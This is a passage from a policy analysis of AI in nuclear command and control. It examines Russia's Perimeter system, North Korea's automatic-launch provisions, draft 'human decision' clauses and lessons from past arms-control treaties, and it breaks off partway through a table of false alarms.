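Russia also has a fallback in case an attack kills its leaders. The Soviet Union brought Perimeter (or Perimetr) into service in 1985, and General Sergei Karakaev of the Russian missile forces confirmed its existence to a newspaper in 2011, according to *Russia's Dead Hand Soviet-Built Nuclear Doomsday Device*, an article on Military.com. Much of the public description goes back to a few people, among them Valery Yarynich, who helped to build the system, and David Hoffman, who wrote a book about it. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, which quotes Hoffman, IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* and ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* together give this sequence:

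1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis, which gives permission for a launch in advance.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on home soil.
3. The system checks whether any communication links to the leadership survive.
4. If none does, duty officers in a deep bunker can launch special command rockets.
5. The command rockets transmit a launch signal to ordinary nuclear missiles in their silos.

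Perimeter therefore automatically detects an attack, tests whether the leadership is still there, and relays the order. People switch it on and decide whether to fire the command rockets. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe it as automatically delegating launch authority to a lower-level official. The popular name "Dead Hand" suggests that it launches by itself, which goes beyond these accounts.

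The officers' freedom to refuse is much harder to establish. They would be underground and out of contact, with sensors indicating that nuclear weapons had hit their country. No public source shows whether their instructions allow them to hold fire. If the command rockets signal directly to the missiles, as the accounts imply, the crews at the silos may also be unable to stop the launch.

It is also unclear how Perimeter works today. Russian state media suggest that it now includes early-warning radars. If a radar warning could replace the evidence of an explosion, the officers might gain their authority before any warhead had landed, and a false alarm would be far more dangerous. But state media have an obvious motive to make the system sound formidable. Saltini found Russian experts who discuss AI for "semi-automatic launch order transmission", which is evidence of interest but not of use.

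### Why fear of decapitation favours automation

A decapitation strike is an attack that aims to kill a country's leaders. A government that fears one can launch its weapons before its leaders die, or arrange for other people or an automated system to retaliate. It can also protect its leaders and weapons better, but that takes money and time. Automation is most attractive to a government that cannot afford this protection and does not trust subordinates with the authority to launch.

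McGuire uses this reasoning to explain the difference between Russia and the United States. In his account, Moscow wanted an automated system because it doubted that its people would use the weapons, particularly after a decapitation strike, while Washington would gain little from one because it is confident that its forces would obey the President. This is an American official's view of the Russian military, and the design of Perimeter only partly supports it. Perimeter leaves the last step to a few officers in a bunker, which a government that distrusted all its officers would be unlikely to do.

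North Korea's laws reflect its fear of decapitation. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that a 2022 law gave Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear use, but added that if an attack endangers his command, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The constitution now covers the same case in Article 89, which 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) explains lets Kim delegate a nuclear counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command, whose members he appoints. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that South Korea released a copy in May 2026 and that North Korea itself put the text online in November.

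North Korea's wording on automatic launch dates from 2022, although some press reports presented the automatic strike as new in 2026. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* calls the constitutional change a likely response to the US seizure of Venezuela's president and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in 2026. Those events may have influenced the constitution, but this wording predates them. 38 North thinks it highly probable that the article on automatic launch only publicises existing war plans.

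"Automatically" could still leave the launch decision to a person. According to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the analyst Ankit Panda thought in 2022 that the wording might mean a designated senior official would authorise the strikes. The constitution's option to delegate fits his reading better than it fits a launch by computer. Critics in bne IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* warn that a cyber operation or a technical fault could cut the leadership's communications, and that the people or machines with delegated authority might mistake this for an attack.

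Schwartz and Horowitz report that two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks for an automated U.S. retaliatory system to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing the President and the likely successors before any of them could order it. If retaliation no longer depended on their survival, killing them would not prevent it, so the enemy would be less likely to attack. Automation would also shorten U.S. response time.

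The argument is coherent, but it assumes that a first strike could prevent every valid order. McGuire believes the existing backups would work, and no public evidence can settle the matter. Even if he is wrong, Lowther and McGiffin's goal does not obviously require a machine to launch. A system that passed authority to surviving officers would also deny an enemy the benefit of killing the President. A fully automatic version would add some speed and certainty, but nobody would be there to notice if the sensors were wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automated launch partly because the software could malfunction or be hacked. They say a state might also use automated launch to make its threats more convincing. They think the best way to reduce the temptation to automate is for states to make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy.

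A fallback could in principle make a country safer, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway can wait to see whether a warning is real. That would reduce the chance of launching on a false alarm but add the risk that the fallback itself goes wrong. A blanket ban on fallbacks might push a frightened government back to launching on warning.

### What governments have said about AI

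China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all affirmed human control over nuclear use, but they have said much less about AI in the rest of their nuclear systems. The British defence ministry told Parliament in 2025 that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way. Saltini reports that France is more worried about other nuclear powers relying too heavily on AI than about its own use. She also reports a Chinese position that nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic forces, which would not restrict AI in a state's own command system.

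Saltini also compared what officials and experts in these four countries and Russia say about possible uses of AI. For early warning, she found official statements of interest from the United States, France and China, but only experts' views from Britain and Russia. These sources show what governments or specialists consider useful, but they do not prove that anyone has installed AI for that purpose.

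Russia has no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. The closest is Karakaev's December 2024 interview with the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*. He called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", because his forces had not fully studied even the AI they were introducing for routine tasks. He added that weapons of such power need constant human attention. As "currently" suggests, this assurance rests partly on the technology being immature, and a statement in an interview is not binding.

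Pakistan endorsed the 2024 REAIM summit's *Blueprint for Action*, which includes a point on maintaining human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues treat this as an exception, because both Pakistan and India mostly discuss military AI without mentioning nuclear weapons. In India, retired officers and academics have argued for human oversight, and one writer urged the government to declare that AI will not launch nuclear weapons autonomously. India's official documents largely avoid the subject.

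Even less is on record about Israel and North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly issue a policy on how it controls them or sign any text that requires a public declaration. North Korea has published rules on who may order a launch but no clear position on AI. Its law shows that it wants retaliation to be certain, which is a reason to suspect that it is interested in automation, but there is no public evidence that it has automated anything.

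### What "human control" means in different capitals

Governments that agree on "human control" may have different arrangements in mind. One may mean a human in the loop, who has to act before the machine can proceed, while another may mean a human on the loop, who supervises a machine that proceeds unless stopped. Su and colleagues find that states have not defined these terms or "meaningful human control" clearly enough to build common standards on them.

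Much of the vocabulary comes from a separate debate on autonomous conventional weapons, where the United States avoids the word "control". Its directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, whom Su and colleagues cite, argues that "human in the loop" misleadingly suggests that someone stays in contact with a weapon from launch to impact. Yet the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review uses "human in the loop" for nuclear decisions, so US policy sets a higher standard for those decisions. Britain says the human role should vary with the weapon and the circumstances. Russia considers it inappropriate even to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement, so it is unlikely to sign any text that defines them.

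Definitions from the debate on conventional weapons also fit nuclear forces poorly. A 2024 UN report on that debate lists what human operators should be able to do, including change a weapon's mission and interrupt or deactivate it. Nobody can do these things to a ballistic missile in flight, so a nuclear commitment would have to apply the requirement before launch, when a person can still refuse to launch.

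Doctrine also affects what a commitment means. A state that will only retaliate can ask its leader to confirm that an attack has happened, but a state that permits first use needs its leader to judge, for example, whether a conventional defeat threatens the country's survival, which sensors cannot detect. Saltini finds disagreement over "humans in the loop" even among states that all reject complete automation. The American, British and French positions emphasise a human decision or intervention, China's official position was ambiguous when she wrote in 2023, and the extent of human control in Russia was open to debate.

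Officials from non-nuclear states raised a different objection when the United States sought support for its 2023 declaration on military AI. They feared that a sentence requiring humans to decide on nuclear use would imply that such a decision could be legitimate, and the United States left the sentence out. Drafters could avoid this implication with a prohibition such as "no machine shall decide to use nuclear weapons", which does not affirm that any person may.

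### Three clauses and three simplified systems

Applying draft clauses to particular systems shows where their meaning breaks down. Three clauses represent the main proposals:

- **Human decision:** A human must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.
- **No increase:** AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use.
- **Numerical limit:** The probability of an accidental launch must stay below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, the figure that Saltini and Pan offered as an illustration.

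The three systems are deliberately simple. In the launch-on-warning system, sensors report an attack and the leader has a few minutes to decide. In the delegated fallback, which resembles Perimeter, officers gain authority when sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership is lost. In the submarine force, the leader writes sealed orders before each patrol, and the commander opens them if there are strong signs that the government no longer exists. This last system is invented and does not describe the actual British or French arrangements.

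| Clause | System | Forbids | Permits | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Launch on warning | A launch that sensors trigger directly | AI that reports an attack and recommends a response | Whether approving a recommendation in a minute or two is a decision |
| Human decision | Delegated fallback | A launch that no person ever decided on | A launch by the officers | Whether switching the system on counts as the decision |
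| Human decision | Sealed orders | A computer that fires when messages stop | A launch by the commander | Whether the leader or the commander decides |
| No increase | Launch on warning | AI that makes false warnings more frequent or more convincing | The launch-on-warning posture itself | What to compare the new system with |
| No increase | Delegated fallback | AI that mistakes other events for nuclear explosions more often | An existing fallback without AI, however dangerous | Whether more certain retaliation raises or lowers the risk |
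| No increase | Sealed orders | AI that wrongly concludes more often that the government is gone | AI that helps messages reach the submarine | Whether a rival breaks the rule by using AI to find the submarine |
| Numerical limit | Launch on warning | The posture itself, if the total risk is too high | Any AI that keeps the total below the limit | How to estimate a leader's response to a false warning |
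| Numerical limit | Delegated fallback | A fallback above the limit, with or without AI | A fully automatic launch system below the limit | How to count a risk that exists mainly in crises |
| Numerical limit | Sealed orders | Orders that make a mistaken launch too likely | Sealed orders with no new decision by the leader | Whether a launch under valid orders, but on false signs of war, is accidental |

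The effect of the human-decision clause depends on when the decision must be made. Suppose a leader in a crisis switches on a system that will launch nuclear weapons by itself if certain sensors are triggered. The leader has, in a sense, decided to use nuclear weapons in those circumstances. If that advance decision counts, the clause permits the kind of system that most of its supporters want to ban.

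Negotiators could close this gap by requiring a person to decide after evidence of an attack has appeared. That wording excludes the automatic system, but the submarine force would comply only if the commander's act counted as the decision, because the leader may have written the orders months earlier and could be dead. If the text instead required the national leader to decide in person at the time, it would ban sealed orders, Perimeter and North Korea's delegation, and governments that rely on such arrangements would refuse to sign.

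A text that covered all three systems without permitting automatic launch might read: "No nuclear weapon shall be launched unless an authorised person, who has seen the available evidence and is able to refuse, decides to launch it." The leader, the bunker officer and the submarine commander could each be that person. The clause does not specify how good the evidence must be or how long the person must have to consider it. It would also force some governments to clarify matters they may prefer to leave vague. Russia would have to accept that Perimeter's officers may decline to launch, and North Korea would have to explain what "automatically" means. "Able to refuse" could mean either that an officer is physically free to do nothing or that the officer's orders permit it.

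The no-increase clause needs a baseline. A government could compare its new warning system with the one it had when it signed, or with a version of the new system without AI. The first comparison is possible, but it would also attribute to AI the effects of new missiles and worse relations with a rival. The second gets harder every year, because after a decade there may be no version without AI to compare.

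The phrase "risk of nuclear use" is just as troublesome in the fallback case. AI that makes retaliation more certain increases the chance of nuclear use once an attack has begun. The state that owns it will argue that more certain retaliation deters the attack and so lowers the overall risk. Both claims can be true, but nobody can measure the deterrent effect. The clause would be much clearer if it referred only to accidental launch, the danger Saltini and Pan mainly had in mind.

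The numerical limit avoids the argument over what counts as AI or as a decision. But it is the only one of the three clauses that would permit fully automatic launch under every reading, if the calculated risk were low enough. Anyone who believes, as Vaddi does, that nuclear use is a political decision for a person to make would find this unacceptable, however low the limit.

The limit also requires people in some systems to be more reliable than people in others. Suppose a serious false warning reaches the leader of a launch-on-warning state once every ten years. To stay below the limit, the leader's chance of launching by mistake would have to be below 1 in 1,000,000 each time. If, once in a hundred years, a submarine receives every sign that its government has been destroyed when it has not, the commander's chance of launching by mistake would have to be below 1 in 100,000. For a fallback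 that leaders switch on once in twenty years, the chance of an accident each time would have to be below 1 in 500,000. These rates are invented, but with any figures, the more often a system puts someone in a position to launch on false information, the more reliable that person and the other safeguards must be.

A yearly average is also a poor measure for the fallback, which may pose almost no danger for nineteen years and then pose nearly all its risk in a single week. A government could meet the limit on average and still be far above it when other countries cared most. Drafters could add a separate limit for periods of high alert, but states would then have to reveal, or at least define, when such a period begins.

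### Who would have to change most

A commitment that applies clearly to every system can still burden some far more than others. Suppose one state is close to its rival, has few sensors and keeps vulnerable missiles ready to fire, so its yearly risk of accidental launch is 1 in 10,000. Suppose another is far from its enemies and relies on submarines, and its yearly risk is 1 in 5,000,000.

Under the no-increase clause, both states can leave their systems as they are, so the exposed state may keep a risk 500 times as high as the other's. The safer state would break the rule if AI raised its own risk from 1 in 5,000,000 to 1 in 4,000,000, even though it would still be far safer than the exposed state. The clause lets states keep whatever dangers existed when they signed it, and it is strictest towards those that had already removed theirs.

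The numerical limit reverses this. To get below 1 in 10,000,000, the safer state has to halve its risk. The exposed state has to make accidents more than a thousand times less likely, and it may have less money and more reason to fear that slower procedures would leave it defenceless. Because the exposed state accounts for 99.8 per cent of the two countries' combined risk, a tenfold improvement in that state reduces the combined risk almost as much as a tenfold improvement in both. This is a strong practical reason to concentrate on the most dangerous system, though its owner would probably consider that unfair.

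A state's risk depends partly on its rivals. Pakistan has only seconds of warning because of geography and Indian missiles, and South Korea and the United States have simulated decapitation strikes against North Korea in their exercises. Podvig (2006) argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that cutting the missiles on high alert to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the danger, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. If he is right, limiting only the vulnerable state does not address the cause of its haste. A fairer bargain would also restrict the stronger state, for instance by ruling out attacks on command systems. China's stated position on AI and strategic forces leans toward such restrictions, though Vaddi doubts that Washington would give up the ability to find enemy submarines.

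A rich country that keeps its missiles ready to fire within minutes may run a higher risk of accidental launch than a poor one that stores its warheads apart from its missiles. A common numerical limit on that risk could therefore demand more of the United States and Russia than of Britain and France. The two largest nuclear powers would then have the strongest reasons to oppose the limit, even if they considered it fair to Pakistan.

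States might agree more readily to reduce risk by the same proportion than to meet the same risk level. Each could start from its own risk estimate and make the reduction over an agreed period, but all would have to require from the start that a person decide on any launch. The exposed state in the example would have to improve tenfold instead of a thousandfold, and would still provide nearly all of the benefit. Richer states could help others with safeguards, and Su and colleagues point to past cooperation among nuclear-armed states on coded locks as a model. Governments would have an incentive to exaggerate their initial risk so that later reductions looked larger, although few would want to announce that their nuclear forces were dangerous.

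## How earlier treaties were worded to cover new technology

A commitment on AI in NC3 would have to cover systems that nobody has built yet. Negotiators have had the same problem with other weapons, and one early attempt failed because it described the device too specifically. According to CNAS, governments meeting at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas in canisters, and Germany used this gap in its early gas attacks of the First World War. CNAS concludes that a rule written before a technology has matured is more likely to succeed if it defines the weapon by its purpose, as in the ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently. Later negotiators often chose broader wording, some of which caused other problems.

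### The 1971 agreement on accidental war

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its organisational and technical arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. According to the official summary that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, they also agreed to notify each other immediately of dangerous incidents, to use the hotline when a situation needed prompt clarification, and to consult on questions that arose. The agreement took effect the same day and has no end date.

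The wording suited two governments that kept their safeguards secret and would probably not have let a rival prescribe them. Because it names no technology, it applied to the coded locks of 1971 and also applies to a language model in a warning centre. Washington and Moscow therefore already have a technology-neutral commitment on accidental nuclear use. On paper it is more ambitious than Saltini and Pan's general goal, because the 1971 text refers to improvement, while their goal is only to stop AI from making matters worse.

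The phrase "as it deems necessary" is the problem, because a government that changed nothing for ten years could reply that it had considered nothing necessary. Almost the only clear breach would be for a government to admit officially that its safeguards needed work and that it had decided against doing it. The two sides could discuss such matters, but neither had to accept the other's view of what was necessary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* records that in 1972 their arms-control delegations provisionally agreed to handle consultations under the agreement until a standing commission existed.

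There is little evidence that the agreement improved any particular safeguard. The coded control devices on American Trident missiles, for instance, seem to have resulted more from the Kirkpatrick review nearly twenty years later than from the agreement, which let each side define its own duty.

The text also has a gap that matters for AI. If a President orders a launch because of a false warning, the launch is authorised, and lawyers could argue over whether it is accidental. The notification and hotline provisions address the danger of such a launch better than the clause on safeguards.

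A numerical safety goal would provide the measure that the 1971 agreement lacks, though each government would still judge its own result. In the meantime, the two governments could record that their "technical arrangements" include software, using the consultations they have already promised to hold. This would not require a new treaty, but it would leave out China and the other nuclear-armed states.

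### The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose because they can be made from substances that ordinary factories use. Banning the substances themselves would have closed much of industry, and a list of forbidden chemicals would have missed any invented later.

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, regardless of its origin or how it was made. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Because the definition covers all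 toxic chemicals, with exceptions only for these purposes, a new poison falls under the ban without any decision by the member states.

The phrase "types and quantities" is important because nobody can observe an intention, but the amount of a chemical held can show whether its stated purpose is plausible. A laboratory with a few grams of a nerve agent can plausibly claim to be testing gas masks, but a government with several tonnes of it cannot.

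The convention also has schedules, which list the chemicals subject to verification measures. The OPCW (2019) states that these schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The distinction became important after March 2018, when someone tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) notes that the substance was on no schedule, and that a second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June led to a death. The attack was still a use of a chemical weapon, because the poison was toxic and was meant to kill. Its absence from the schedules meant only that the verification rules for listed chemicals did not apply to it. Members now have to declare the Salisbury agent, as the Arms Control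 Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains.

Countries can change the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of chemicals, without the full amendment procedure. The treaty article, reproduced on the U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention website, allows a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including every change to the schedules. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this procedure to propose two families of chemicals. They described each family by a general formula, so that one entry covered many related compounds and a chemist could not evade it by slightly changing one part of the molecule.

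In January 2019 the organisation's executive council recommended the change. A member state objected within the 90-day limit, which sent the proposal to the full conference of member states. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia at first opposed the proposal but changed its position after others accepted a Russian proposal to add further chemicals. Russia had revised its text after talks with the three sponsors, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents to list* describes them as the first additions since the convention came into force more than two decades earlier.

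The new lists soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Two laboratories working for the OPCW (2020) found traces of a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed chemicals but was not listed. Sputnik (2020) reported that Russia's foreign ministry emphasised this in its reply. The omission is not a legal defence, because an unlisted poison is still a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill. But in public argument, a missing entry can make a clear prohibition look doubtful.

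The purpose-based definition closed a gap in the lists, but it could not establish who was responsible. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether the amendment solved the convention's problems of compliance and accountability or only masked them for a time. The list of permitted purposes is also a weak point because it can produce untidy results. For example, police may use riot-control agents on civilians, but soldiers may not use them on other soldiers.

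Applying the convention's approach to AI in nuclear forces would mean banning a function, "by whatever method", and separately listing the systems that states must declare. A launch system that used a future technique would fall under the ban before anyone added it to the list. It is difficult to find an outward sign of purpose that would serve as quantity does for chemicals. The best sign may be the software's connections, since a program with no path to the launch network cannot send a launch order. Connections are a much less useful sign for a general-purpose model that helps an analyst write an assessment, because the same model does the same work in thousands of offices.

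### The dispute over Agreed Statement D

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 contained a clause written for technology that did not yet exist. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prevent nationwide missile defences, so that each side's missiles could still get through in retaliation. They allowed each other two small defence sites, later reduced to one. Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory, currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*). Article V bans developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

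The negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty foresaw that a technology such as the laser might one day replace interceptor missiles. Agreed Statement D covered future systems "based on other physical principles" whose parts could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. If either side created such a system, specific limits on it would be "subject to discussion" in a joint commission and to agreement through the treaty's amendment procedure.

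By 1985 the United States had a reason to revisit the ABM Treaty's wording, because President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was exploring new missile defences, some of them for use in space. Harbour's *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* recounts that on 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts".

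On the traditional, narrow reading, Article II defines an ABM system by what it does, and the word "currently" shows that the three devices it lists were only examples from 1972. A space-based laser that shoots down missiles is therefore an ABM system, and Article V bans testing it. Statement D would still have a use at the agreed sites, where the treaty allowed fixed, land-based systems, because it would stop either side from putting a new technology there before they had agreed on limits.

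Supporters of the broad reading argued that Article II covers only the three devices it names, because otherwise the negotiators would not have needed Statement D, a separate statement about new ones. It refers to systems already "created" and mentions deployment, but not development or testing. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, written by supporters of strategic defence, called the text at best ambiguous and said it clearly treated advanced technologies differently. The paper also listed what the narrow reading would rule out, including realistic tests in space of space-based rockets.

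The narrow reading seems the stronger one. "Currently" has little point if the list is closed, and the stated purpose of Statement D is to ensure that neither side deploys defences beyond those the treaty allows. In its own analysis, the U.S. State Department said the treaty prohibited deploying systems with new types of basic components. But that statement does not settle whether the treaty allowed testing them, which was what the two camps disputed. The administration soon said it would keep its programme within the narrow reading as a matter of policy, while maintaining that the law did not require it to.

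The joint commission could not resolve a disagreement of this kind, because any amendment needed both governments' consent. A review clause is also of little use for updating a treaty when one party doubts its premise. At the first five-yearly review, in 1977, the two governments agreed that the treaty was working well. By a review in the later 1980s, American negotiators had instructions to reject any language suggesting that it was "working effectively" or that mutual vulnerability was a workable long-term basis for security, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

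The two sides recorded what they meant more clearly when one of them asked in advance. During the original talks, the US delegation asked whether the ban on mobile systems ruled out any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent fixed type. The Soviet delegation replied in April 1972 that there was a general common understanding on the matter, and the exchange became part of the published record. The agreed statements and common understandings contain no equally plain exchange about testing lasers in space.

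Defining a system by its function caused another difficulty in the 1990s, when both countries wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not restrict. Under the compromise described in the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second were exempt from the treaty's limits, as long as nobody tested them against target missiles with speeds above 5 kilometres per second and ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Each country still had to judge for itself whether its systems with faster interceptors complied.

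These figures allowed a rival to judge a system by tests it could observe rather than by the system's purpose, but the dispute continued. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, Russia's parliament in 2000 made the START II reductions treaty conditional on American ratification of the 1997 missile-defence agreements, and formal negotiations on further cuts never began. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

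A text on NC3 could repeat the mistake in Article II by banning "artificial intelligence, currently consisting of" neural networks and language models. A government with a new technique could then argue, as McFarlane did, that the text didn't cover it. Drafters should also name each stage of work they want to restrict. Many governments might accept a ban on connecting an automatic launch system to real weapons but insist on simulating one, if only to understand a rival's. A text that mentioned only deployment would allow such simulations, so drafters should decide in advance whether they want to permit them.

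### New START's "new kinds" of weapons

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. Its negotiators expected both countries to modernise, and they divided future weapons into two groups. A "new type" was a new model of something the treaty already defined, such as an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the limits applied to it automatically. A "new kind" was a strategic-range offensive weapon that fitted none of the definitions.

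For new kinds of strategic offensive arms, Article V of New START gave each side only the right to raise the matter in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission. According to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, either side could already put any issue on the commission's agenda, so the paragraph was there "only for emphasis". If one country objected to a system the other was deploying, the deploying country had to try to resolve the issue in the commission, but it did not have to delay deployment during the talks. The treaty also did not define "strategic offensive arms".

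The United States had an interest in keeping the clause weak, because a stricter one might have brought its plans for long-range conventional weapons before the commission. During the negotiations it stated that it would not regard future long-range non-nuclear weapons as "new kinds" if they did not meet the treaty's other definitions. In a letter included in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), President Obama assured senators that the treaty did not constrain current or planned American long-range conventional weapons.

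The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) reports that two senior US officials told a Senate committee in May 2019 that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic arms that would not count under the treaty. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, was hard to bring under the treaty because it is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber. Russia did not accept that the limits covered such weapons, and the text gave the United States no way to insist that they did.

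New START's provisions applied to Avangard, a Russian hypersonic glide vehicle, because Russia launches it from an intercontinental ballistic missile. Péczeli (2024) notes in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that the treaty did not cover weapons that spend less than half of their flight on a ballistic path, which leaves out hypersonic gliders as such. The treaty's old definition of a missile therefore did more to control Avangard than the clause that negotiators had written for new technology.

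Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*, which ended the legal basis for using its commission. A mechanism for updating a commitment on AI would have the same weakness if it were part of a fixed-term treaty. Péczeli proposes that a successor treaty explicitly include ground-launched gliders of intercontinental range, whatever they carry. That would close a known gap, but again by naming a device.

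The clause on new kinds could easily be adapted to NC3, with states promising to discuss any "new kind of AI" that one of them thought dangerous. Such a promise would not restrict deployment, however. If a country learned of a rival's automated targeting system and asked for a meeting, the rival could put the system into service before the meeting without breaking its promise.

### Comparing the provisions

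The table sets out what each provision names, how the parties could update it, and how its wording affected evasion.

| Provision | What it names | How the parties could update it | Effect on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement | A result, with no measure | Consultation and agreed amendment | Little to evade, because each side judged its own measures |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, definition | A purpose | Full treaty amendment | Prevented a legal escape through unlisted poisons |
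| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Chemicals and families of chemicals | Simplified procedure for technical changes | Missed the agent used against Navalny |
| ABM Treaty, Article II and Statement D | A function, followed by the devices of 1972 | Joint commission and agreed amendment | Gave one side an argument for testing new defences |
| New START, new kinds | A category of weapon that the treaty did not define | Joint commission, if both sides agreed | Allowed deployment while the sides disagreed |

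Broad wording worked best in the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of chemical weapons, which was backed by a flat prohibition. The other broad texts led either to discussion or to a duty that each state judged for itself. Broad wording therefore probably invited evasion only when combined with a weak or unclear obligation. Four agreements are too few to prove this, and they differ in other ways. The convention had 193 members by 2019 and a permanent organisation with its own laboratories. Most states also saw little military value in poison gas, whereas nuclear-armed states value their command systems far more.

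Procedures for updating an agreement mattered less than might be expected. All the agreements had one, but only one of these procedures produced results on a new technology, and that happened after a public attack and with concessions to a state that had objected. The change still took more than two years, which is too slow to keep a list of forbidden AI model types current. A list of forbidden functions, such as "recommends a nuclear strike" or "selects a new target after launch", would need far fewer changes.

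### What this means for drafting

A text for nuclear forces could combine a fixed prohibition with an annex that can be changed. The prohibition could be the clause that lets only an authorised person decide on a launch, with the words "by whatever method" added to cover later techniques. The annex would list functions that states have to explain to one another, and the main text would state that a function's absence from the annex does not permit what the prohibition forbids. That statement would pre-empt the argument that Russia's foreign ministry used in 2020.

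Drafters would also have to decide what a state may do with a disputed new system before the other parties have agreed on how to treat it. On the narrow reading of Statement D, neither side could deploy such a system until both had agreed on limits, whereas New START allowed either side to deploy it at once. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to accept a rule requiring everyone's consent, because it would let rivals veto each improvement to their early warning. They would give up much less if the rule applied only to systems that could launch weapons without a further human decision, since most governments say they do not want such systems.

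A fixed waiting period would be a compromise for warning and decision-support systems. A state would announce what a new system does, but not how it is designed, and wait perhaps 90 days before relying on it, so that others could ask questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 90 days to object to changes in its lists. Governments would want an exception for urgent repairs, which the drafters would have to word as carefully as the rule, because a state in a hurry would first try to use the exception to avoid the wait.

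Formal treaties may not be possible. Péczeli thinks they mostly won't work for AI because it has civilian as well as military uses, nobody has an effective way to verify limits on it, and governments lack the will. She sees political commitments as quicker to negotiate and easier to adapt, but also easier to abandon. A political statement that named "AI" without saying what the systems must not do would give a government as much room for reinterpretation as Article II did, and it would have no withdrawal clause requiring six months' notice.

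The Soviet answer on mobile launchers suggests a simple precaution for either form. Before signing, governments could ask one another how the text applies to specific cases, such as whether switching on an automatic fallback counts as a decision to launch, and publish the answers. If a government refuses to answer, the others at least learn which part of the text it may later want to reinterpret.

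## Whether a human decision-maker makes the system safe enough

A rule that only an authorised person may launch nuclear weapons protects against a false warning only if that person recognises the warning as false. Supporters of such rules can point to Cold War false alarms that people recognised in time. Saltini and Pan, who prefer safety goals, reply that operators may trust a machine too much or have too little time to question it. There is evidence for both views, but none of it comes from people using modern AI in a nuclear crisis.

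### Four false alarms

In each of these cases, warning equipment reported a missile attack that was not happening.

| Alarm | What the machine reported | What people did | Other evidence they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960, US radar in Greenland | A large missile attack from the direction of the Soviet Union | Officers at the air-defence headquarters in Colorado doubted the report and waited | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York |
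| November 1979, US warning computers | A full-scale Soviet missile attack | Fighters took off while officers checked the sensors, then called off the alert within minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
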